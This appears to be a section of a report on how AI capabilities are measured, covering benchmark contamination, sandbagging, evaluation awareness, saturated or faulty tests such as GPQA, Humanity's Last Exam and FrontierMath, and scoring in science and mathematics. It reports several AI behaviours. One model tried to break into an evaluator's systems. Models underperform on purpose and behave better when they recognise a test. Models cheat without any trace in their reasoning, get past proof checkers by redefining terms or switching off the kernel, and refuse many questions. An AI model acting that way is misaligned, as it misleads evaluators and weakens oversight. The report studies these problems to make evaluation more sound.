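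Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model in private. It marks the best version's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Those votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but not the advantage developers gain by learning from private tests what voters prefer.

The same selection happens when a developer runs many benchmarks and reports only those on which its model scored well. Evaluators can avoid it by naming their tests in advance, as the Center did before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

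### Weak elicitation and broken items

Weak elicitation makes scores too low because the testers fail to get the model's best performance. Sometimes the problem is just the format of the answer. For example, a grading program written to match "12" may reject "The answer is 12 apples".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the rankings with those from HELM, an older study. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which all required a free-form answer that matched the key exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. They think the likely cause was a difference in format, because HELM had shown the models some worked examples and they had not. Only three models were in both studies, so the correlations are rough, but the researchers rightly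 dropped those four benchmarks.

Format problems can also distort comparisons. Complicated instructions tend to lower weaker models' scores the most, so the gap between a weak model and a strong one may partly reflect how well each follows instructions.

Testers can improve weak elicitation with better prompts, more tools and further training, but they can never be sure they have found the best method. Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. This is why developers need the safety margins described earlier.

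Broken benchmark items include questions with a missing diagram or a wrong answer in the key, and tasks that nobody could complete. They lower the best models' scores the most, because those models would otherwise have got them right. They can also lead models to behave in unexpected ways. The Decoder describes a cyber task that the UK institute had set up wrongly, leaving it with no solution. One model responded by trying to get into the institute's own testing systems.

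The obvious way to catch mistakes in a benchmark is to have a person solve every item before anyone uses it. Reviewing only the questions that all the strongest models fail takes less work, but it will mostly find mistakes whose correction raises the score. Reviewers should therefore also check a sample of the answers marked correct.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model's score may also be deliberately lower than its ability. Its developer could train it to fail tests of dangerous knowledge, or the model might underperform if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Researchers often call this sandbagging, and it matters most for safety tests, where a low score can lead directly to release.

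Clumsy sandbagging is easy to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right. A model that gets only 10 right can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. More careful sandbagging would produce a believable score, such as that of the model's predecessor, and the total alone wouldn't reveal it.

To check whether a low score hides an ability, testers can briefly train the model on correct answers to similar questions. If the model already had the ability, its score may jump after a few examples, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge should need many more. In 2025, Open Philanthropy still listed the reliability of such training as an open question. It also asked how easily someone could lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test in a hard-to-detect way.

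A model might perform below its ability on one test but not on another, so a normal score on one set of questions, such as the WMDP set that OpenAI used to study underperformance, is only modest reassurance.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use, though recognition alone does not change its score.

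Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the tests, testers will see harmful behaviour 7% of the time. If it recognises 90%, they will see it 1% of the time. A developer could mistake the drop for a large improvement in safety, even though the model's behaviour with real users hadn't changed.

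Counting how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognizes one. The UK institute's 2026 figures on cheating suggest how much such a count could miss. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the written reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action, and in 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cases there was no written reasoning. These figures concern rule-breaking rather than test recognition, but measuring awareness through written reasoning presents the same difficulty.

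A better experiment changes how realistic the test looks but keeps the task the same. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, the original test probably overstated how well it behaves. Testers can build realistic versions from records of real use, although this raises privacy problems. They can also compare the results with what monitors find after release.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude models did in the Anthropic incidents described earlier. Telling a model that nothing is at stake can therefore make it behave worse.

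### Saturation

Wrong answers in the key can saturate a benchmark, so that it no longer separates the best models, well below a score of 100%.

Take a test of 200 questions with a wrong answer in the key for 10 of them. A perfect model gets those 10 marked wrong and scores 95%. Now compare two very good models:

| Share of questions the model really gets right | Score with 10 wrong keys | True failure rate | Apparent failure rate |
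|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93.1% | 2% | 6.9% |
| 99.5% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The second model fails a quarter as often as the first, which could matter a lot to someone who relies on it. Their test scores differ by only about three questions, and luck could easily produce or hide such a gap. A model that scores 98% on this test must have reproduced some of the errors in the answer key, so a score above the ceiling is a sign of contamination rather than greater ability.

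Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models are tested. Desai and colleagues called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 0.05 on a rescaled measure. Only four of their 56 benchmarks were saturated by this definition, but the models they tested ranged from tiny to very large. A benchmark can separate such a varied group well and still be useless for comparing the best models, and the Center's mathematics tests were nearly useless for that purpose.

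A saturated test mostly wastes money when used to compare products, but in a safety assessment it can hide rapid progress, because a model may become far more capable while its score barely changes. Correcting errors in the answer key raises the highest score a model can reach, but once models can answer every question, only harder questions help.

### Construct validity

Even a clean, unsaturated test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A benchmark called "reasoning" might instead measure reading, general knowledge or the ability to follow a format.

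Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the builders of benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper:

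- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available.
- 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match between the model's answer and the key.
- 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.
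- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Usually only one expert judged each paper in the review in full. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and agreement between the two reviews was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of the most influential. Still, errors of judgement are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%.

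Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of the ability to solve such problems. They are less sure that a high score is evidence of general logical reasoning, because the questions also require reading and arithmetic. Giving the model a calculator would deal with the arithmetic, and separate measurements could show how much of the difficulty comes from reading.

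Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores match the benchmarks' labels. If the labels are accurate, rankings of models from two reasoning tests should agree more with each other than with rankings from a knowledge test. But rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge tests as within each group. In a subset of benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

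One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, a woman and a man often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models, so an apparent fall in prejudice may mostly reflect better reasoning.

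Correlations can't prove what a test measures. Taller children tend to be heavier, but height and weight are different. Large, well-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, which could make scores on tests of separate abilities correlate. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. Their results are a good reason to look closely at a benchmark's questions, but weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are one ability.

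### What the remedies cost

Secret questions are the most direct protection against contamination. In a road map dated July 24, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of voluntary tests on data that developers never see. Outside organisations supply a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests.

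AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and one model's results. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks all involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and evaluation was due to begin in August. None covers mathematics, code or general reasoning. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks. Entry is also voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part.

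When a test is kept secret, as with DualChem and PortBench, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, a group in which it includes Scale AI and Chatbot Arena. A government body without a product to sell is easier to trust than a company that also sells training data, but it can still make mistakes.

Test questions may not stay secret for long. Singh and colleagues point out that when Arena reaches a model through the developer's servers, the developer can collect every request. A developer can do this in any secret test of a closed model, unless it agrees not to keep the questions or the evaluator runs the model elsewhere. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-2 calls the questions that CAISI used "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen them.

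Fresh questions avoid some of this, since a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. But they are expensive to write, and later models may train on them. A new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so evaluators need to run some of the same models on both before they can compare scores over time. If the new questions closely resemble the old ones, the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen items could inflate the new scores too, so new kinds of task offer better protection.

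Outside auditors can catch problems that keeping questions secret or writing new ones doesn't fix, such as weak prompts, loopholes in the scoring and unflattering results that a company didn't publish. But auditors need the full test records, and sometimes the model without its safeguards. Open Philanthropy warned that tighter security at AI companies would make this access harder to get. Publishing the records would expose the questions, so the best compromise may be to give the records to a few auditors immediately and publish them once the test is no longer used.

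An evaluator with a limited budget should spend it according to the decision the score will inform. For comparing products, secret and varied questions are probably the best use of the money, because contamination and selective reporting favour some companies over others. Before the release of a model that may be dangerous, it makes more sense to pay for strong elicitation and for outsiders who will try to prove the low scores wrong.

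## How is ability in science measured?

Most measures of scientific ability began as exams because they are easy to mark. In about two years, GPQA-Diamond, one of the two science tests in the Center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from very hard to nearly useless for comparing the best models.

### GPQA, from hard exam to retirement

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), published by Rein and colleagues in 2024, has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how people scored. Those who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that they identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but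 got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In one of the worked examples that testers can show a model before the exam, one of two chemists complains that "my compounds are on top of each other", and the model has to choose what this means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, so they end up in nearly the same place in chromatography, a common way to separate mixtures. A search engine is little help to someone who doesn't already know that the remark is about chromatography.

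The Diamond subset has 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Requiring both experts to be correct protects well against mistakes in the answer key, since a mistake would survive only if both chose the same wrong option. But it also means that those experts scored 100% on Diamond by construction. People often compare a model's score on Diamond with the experts' 65% on the full set, which is not a fair comparison.

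GPT-4 got 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists OpenAI's o1 at 73% and GPT-5 at 86%. As of September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers. The top eleven models were within 2.3 points of each other, a gap of fewer than five questions. GPT-5.5 scored 93% there, about three points below its score in the Center's test. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

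Safeguards have also made these scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 refused so many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the testers passed the refused ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. Together, the two models scored 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 55.56% when refusals are counted as failures, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied about 75 of the correct answers. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, but the lower one is closer to the performance a biology student would get from the model.

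### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be much harder than MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. By the time HLE came out in January 2025, the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the HLE paper that *Nature* published in January 2026. HLE has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities.

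For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors had to submit questions with precise answers, and the organisers kept only those that leading models got wrong. Reviewers then rated the remaining questions, but they didn't have to check a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, grew suspicious when it tried its own agent on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It used the agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research supported about half of the official answers and directly contradicted about 30% (FutureHouse's exact figure was 29%, give or take 3.7 points). The verdict on the other 20% depended on how one read the question.

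*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) quotes some of the faulty questions. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, so a model that gave a sensible answer would be marked wrong. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, it is probably a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it.

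When Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, ran their own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They replied that such disagreement is normal for expert-level tests, and that doctors often disagree about complicated cases. They also found that the 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

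That explains most of the gap between the two audits, and a paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. But even the makers' lower figure is larger than the differences between leading models, so the exam is still not a reliable way to rank them.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions. The team accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They checked the wording, the answer and the worked explanation, so a repair didn't always mean that the answer had been wrong. After the changes, eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on average, and 30–40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Some of this gain may result from the audit's method, because the team used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, although human experts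 made the final decisions.

### Why choosing questions that models fail collects mistakes

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key has an error, so a filter that keeps only questions marked wrong keeps both kinds.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer in the key. The models used as a filter solve 80% of the sound questions and never happen to match a wrong key. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 21%, without anyone becoming more careless. In general, if a share *e* of the submissions is faulty and the models solve a share *a* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

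*e* / ( *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) ).

If models solved 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions that remain would be faulty. The method therefore gets worse as models improve, which is a problem because better models are the reason harder questions are needed.

The filter also affects how to interpret the first scores. Models used in the filtering will score close to zero because the organisers removed nearly everything they could do. When a later model scores 20%, some of the rise may occur only because it has different weaknesses than the filtering models.

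GPQA-Diamond consists of questions that non-experts got wrong and two experts got right. An exam that instead selects questions that models get wrong also needs two experts to answer each one correctly, although for some questions there may be only a handful of people in the world who could.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that the Center for AI Safety updated on September 17, 2026, after a year of corrections. This version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones that HLE's makers had held back. They intend it for use once models reach the "noise ceiling" that errors in the original place on scores. That ceiling would be about 85% if every answer that experts disputed were wrong. Anthropic's highest published HLE scores for Claude Fable 5.1, as Vellum reports them, were 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with tools.

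A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on it in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Fable 5.1 with 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, so Opus 5.5's lead over Astra came entirely from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and Astra 50%. Knowing more obscure facts is useful to a scientist, but a good library or search tool can make up for much of the difference.

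### From exam questions to scientific work

In an exam, someone else has chosen the question, made sure it has an answer and supplied the relevant information. Scientists spend much of their time on those steps, so newer tests are designed to cover more of a scientist's work.

One part of ability in science is reading papers, including their figures. A test might ask for a value from a graph, which is easy to mark, or ask which of two conflicting studies had the better control group, which usually takes an expert to mark. Figures may be a particular weakness for current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception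 than with text. Models might also misread graphs, though the pictures in this test were not scientific figures.

Answers about planning and troubleshooting experiments are harder to mark because several plans may work. Evaluators can ask a model to find the one mistake in a written protocol, which has a clear answer, or mark its plan against an expert-written list of what any good plan must include. The virology and DNA-assembly tests described earlier use versions of both approaches. With a list, an unusual plan that would have worked can lose marks, and the only complete check is to do the experiment.

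Another approach is to have a model reproduce a published result from the original data. A program can compare the model's numbers with the published ones. But the model may have memorized the published numbers, and if the paper is wrong, a model that does the analysis properly will lose marks. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by altering the data slightly and working out the new answer themselves. To address the second, they have to reproduce the published result before using it as the answer key.

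### Two tests of research tasks

Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt v2 measure research skills that a model can use entirely on a computer. Together they make up the science part of an index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. The company now lists GPQA-Diamond and the original HLE as legacy tests.

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from five scientific domains. In each task, an agent does a piece of research through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Experts choose and review the tasks. Automatic tests check the agent's work, and the agent gets credit only if the work passes every test. Each model tries every task three times, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

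CritPt v2 contains 70 physics problems at the level of current research. The answers are numbers, formulas or short computer programs, and the benchmark's grading server marks them. The server can run a program on many inputs, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. Models can write and run code but have no internet access, and they try each problem five times. Artificial Analysis uses only the 40 hardest problems, which it keeps private. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

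| Model | HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 59% | 61% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | 34% | 45% |

Opus 5.5 leads on the exam and Astra leads on both research tests. The four-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is only about three tasks, so it could easily be luck. The 11-point gap on CritPt is stronger evidence, though it is based on only 40 problems. On both research tests, the two leaders are far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (its developer had not yet released the weights). Most of the other open models scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, although several scored around 90% on GPQA-Diamond. That contrast is probably the best argument for the newer tests.

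Dropping the easy problems also lowers the CritPt scores. If Astra can solve all 30 dropped problems, its 72% on the hard subset is equivalent to about 84% on all 70. The selection effect described above also applies here, but more weakly. Any faulty problem in the original 70 would almost certainly be among the 40 that remain. CritPt's creators revised the problems first, which should reduce the number of faulty ones.

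Neither test includes work at a laboratory bench, and in both of them a person has already decided which problem is worth solving.

### Discoveries as a measure

A new discovery seems to avoid most of these problems. It can't have been in the training data, there is no answer key that could contain errors, and nobody can object that the task was artificial.

In October 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 found two candidates for a magnetic semiconductor that works at room temperature, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Physicists have wanted such a material for decades because most known magnetic semiconductors stay magnetic only when very cold. It might let one chip both store and process information.

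This is decent evidence that agents can take part in a search for new materials and arrive at specific suggestions, which no multiple-choice exam tests. How much more it shows depends largely on how likely a "candidate" is to have the desired property. Suppose a search covers 10,000 materials, of which 10 have the property. A method that recognises 80% of the real ones and wrongly picks 1% of the others would produce 8 real candidates and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of its candidates would be real. To find out which they are, someone has to make each material, measure it and rule out other explanations, such as tiny magnetic impurities in the sample. Other laboratories then have to get the same result.

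Announcements of success also leave out the number of attempts. Two candidates from three attempts would suggest a very capable system, while two from 3,000 might mainly reflect a large budget. Developers and testers have good reasons to announce successes and few reasons to write about failed runs, so a list of AI discoveries is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. People may also have chosen the problem, narrowed the search or thrown out bad suggestions. An ordinary screening program might have found the same materials, in which case the AI model added speed at most.

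A discovery also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Kelly and colleagues, who ran the test with the coffee mugs, point out that models now contribute to major results in mathematics but still fail at simple tasks. The five best models got 96–98% of the easy questions right on a single try, but only about 86% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and four versions of a question. A research group can still use an unreliable assistant if it can check each suggestion quickly, but the failures matter much more if each check takes a month in the laboratory.

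To measure discovery, evaluators would have to choose the problems in advance, count every attempt, record the cost and the human help, and wait for independent confirmation. The trade magazine R&D World describes a trial that comes closer to this because it included the failures. AI agents with budgets of $3,000 worked for six days. They could review the literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments. The papers they submitted were scored "reject" and "strong reject".

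## How is ability in mathematics measured?

Mathematics is harder to score than it looks, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer and mathematicians mostly write proofs, which have no answer key. It looks like the easiest of the four domains because a calculation has one right answer, which can be checked without a laboratory.

Suppose a test asks for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between five points on it. A model finds that one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, guesses that each extra point doubles the number, and answers 16. The answer is correct, so the model gets full marks, but its rule is false, since six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

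### Three ways to mark an answer

The easiest way to measure mathematical ability is to have a program compare a model's final answer with a key. To make lucky guesses unlikely, test makers ask for answers with many possible values. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for the benchmark FrontierMath, describes answers with at least about 20 digits. Models can still use shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 correctly solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

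The second method is to have people or another AI model grade a written proof. A good grader notices gaps that a program comparing numbers can't detect, but graders also make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

The third method uses a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not match the intended statement. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a careless translation can make a hard conjecture trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which an AI agent disproved a conjecture under one meaning of "density" and proved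 it under another, while a third version is still open.

A model can also try to pass the checker without proving the conjecture. It might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conjecture as an assumption, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a separate program that requires the original statement and definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

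| Method | What it can let through | What it can wrongly reject | Work to mark another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | A right number from a false rule | A right answer, if the key is wrong | Almost none |
| Grading by people or models | A convincing proof with one false step | An unusual proof that the grader doesn't follow | All the grading again |
| Checking in Lean | A valid proof of a badly translated statement | A sound argument that the model can't write in Lean | Almost none |

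### School problems and memorising

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, has about 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. By 2024 the best models scored above 90%, and two groups tested how much of that score came from memorization.

Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems similar to GSM8K's in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

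For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did worse when the numbers changed. In a harder version, the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65%, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, lost about 17%. The researchers concluded that models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data rather than really reasoning.

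That conclusion doesn't hold for later models. In 2026, models solved unpublished research problems and proved open conjectures, which a model that could only replay familiar school problems couldn't do. The experiments are still a good warning about the models of 2024, and about trusting scores on published questions without also testing reworded ones.

### From competitions to proofs

MATH, also from 2021, has 12,500 competition problems with short final answers. The best model scored about 7% at first. On a small sample, a doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a 500-problem subset.

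Testers then turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 15 questions. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 about 74%. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a single exam gives only a rough measure of ability. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly in competitions of this kind.

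Models that scored well on final answers at first did poorly at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked models' full solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, and nearly all the models scored under 5%. A few months later, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

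### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create it. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, describes four tiers of difficulty:

1. hard undergraduate or olympiad problems that need more advanced tools;
2. problems for advanced graduate students;
3. exploratory research problems like those a doctoral student meets early on;
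4. short research projects, added in 2025, on which professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent several weeks before turning the result into a question with a checkable answer.

On FrontierMath, a model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI reported that models solved under 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4 in early 2026. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which had no limit on computation, then solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.

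| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% | henry |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | Epoch AI |
| AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% | *AI co-mathematician* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | henry |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% | henry |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | henry |

Some of the jump from 48% to 83% comes from corrections to the questions. OpenAI noticed more mistakes than expected in FrontierMath, so Epoch AI had two AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the share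 of problems solved would level off below 70%, even with many attempts by many models. Faulty problems probably account for part of that apparent limit.

By September 2026, models had solved every remaining Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated. Astra was the first to solve the last unsolved problem, which Pantone had written. He said its solution was close to his own and did not use the numerical shortcuts of earlier models. Astra's score of 97.6% is equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath overall at 94% by September.

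### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only around the time the company announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions, and could see all the problems and solutions except a 50-question holdout set. The promise not to train on them was verbal, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised the "muddled" statements about whether the holdout set already existed, and pointed out that OpenAI would own the statement of every problem.

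Comparing scores on the two groups of problems gives some evidence about whether this access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems to which OpenAI had the solutions, and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 1–3 comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI could read all of those questions and work out the missing solutions itself.

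The success of other companies is more convincing because it shows that high scores don't require access to the problems. OpenAI had exclusive access, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on Tier 4. Seeing the problems may still have helped OpenAI decide what to train its models on.

OpenAI's early scores were higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that this may be partly because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different subset of problems.

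### Unsolved problems as a test

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists these as text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that are hard to grade. They come from its contributors' own research, and nobody has published their solutions. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October, and 30 experts met for two days to grade the anonymous proofs. Wrong answers lost points, so they scored worse than no answer.

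GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra solutions cost over $900 each. Every submission from a system using the open model Kimi K3 had major errors. The graders also found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Checking the solutions against an answer key or in Lean would not have revealed this.

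FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. They were chosen by Bloom, who runs a website about the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He thought a person's solution to any one of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the four other models solved none. Counting the failed attempts, a solution cost about $10,000. Astra solved three more in further attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought Epoch AI's total spending to over $220,000. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts each, so the official score partly depends on luck.

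According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. This total combines different systems and unlimited attempts, so it is not a 25% score for any model. Many of the solutions came from one release by OpenAI.

### How to read OpenAI's October release

Announcements of mathematical results, like those of scientific discoveries, usually leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, call such results "a numerator without a denominator". In August, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per success, but it doesn't show what a customer should expect to pay, because some attempts fail.

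The October release had a denominator. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate was therefore

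372 / 4,000 ≈ 9.3%.

Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18%, which is misleading because some problems have more than one manuscript. The 9.3% figure also overstates the rate of full solutions because it includes partial progress. If, hypothetically, half of the 372 were full solutions, the rate would be under 5%.

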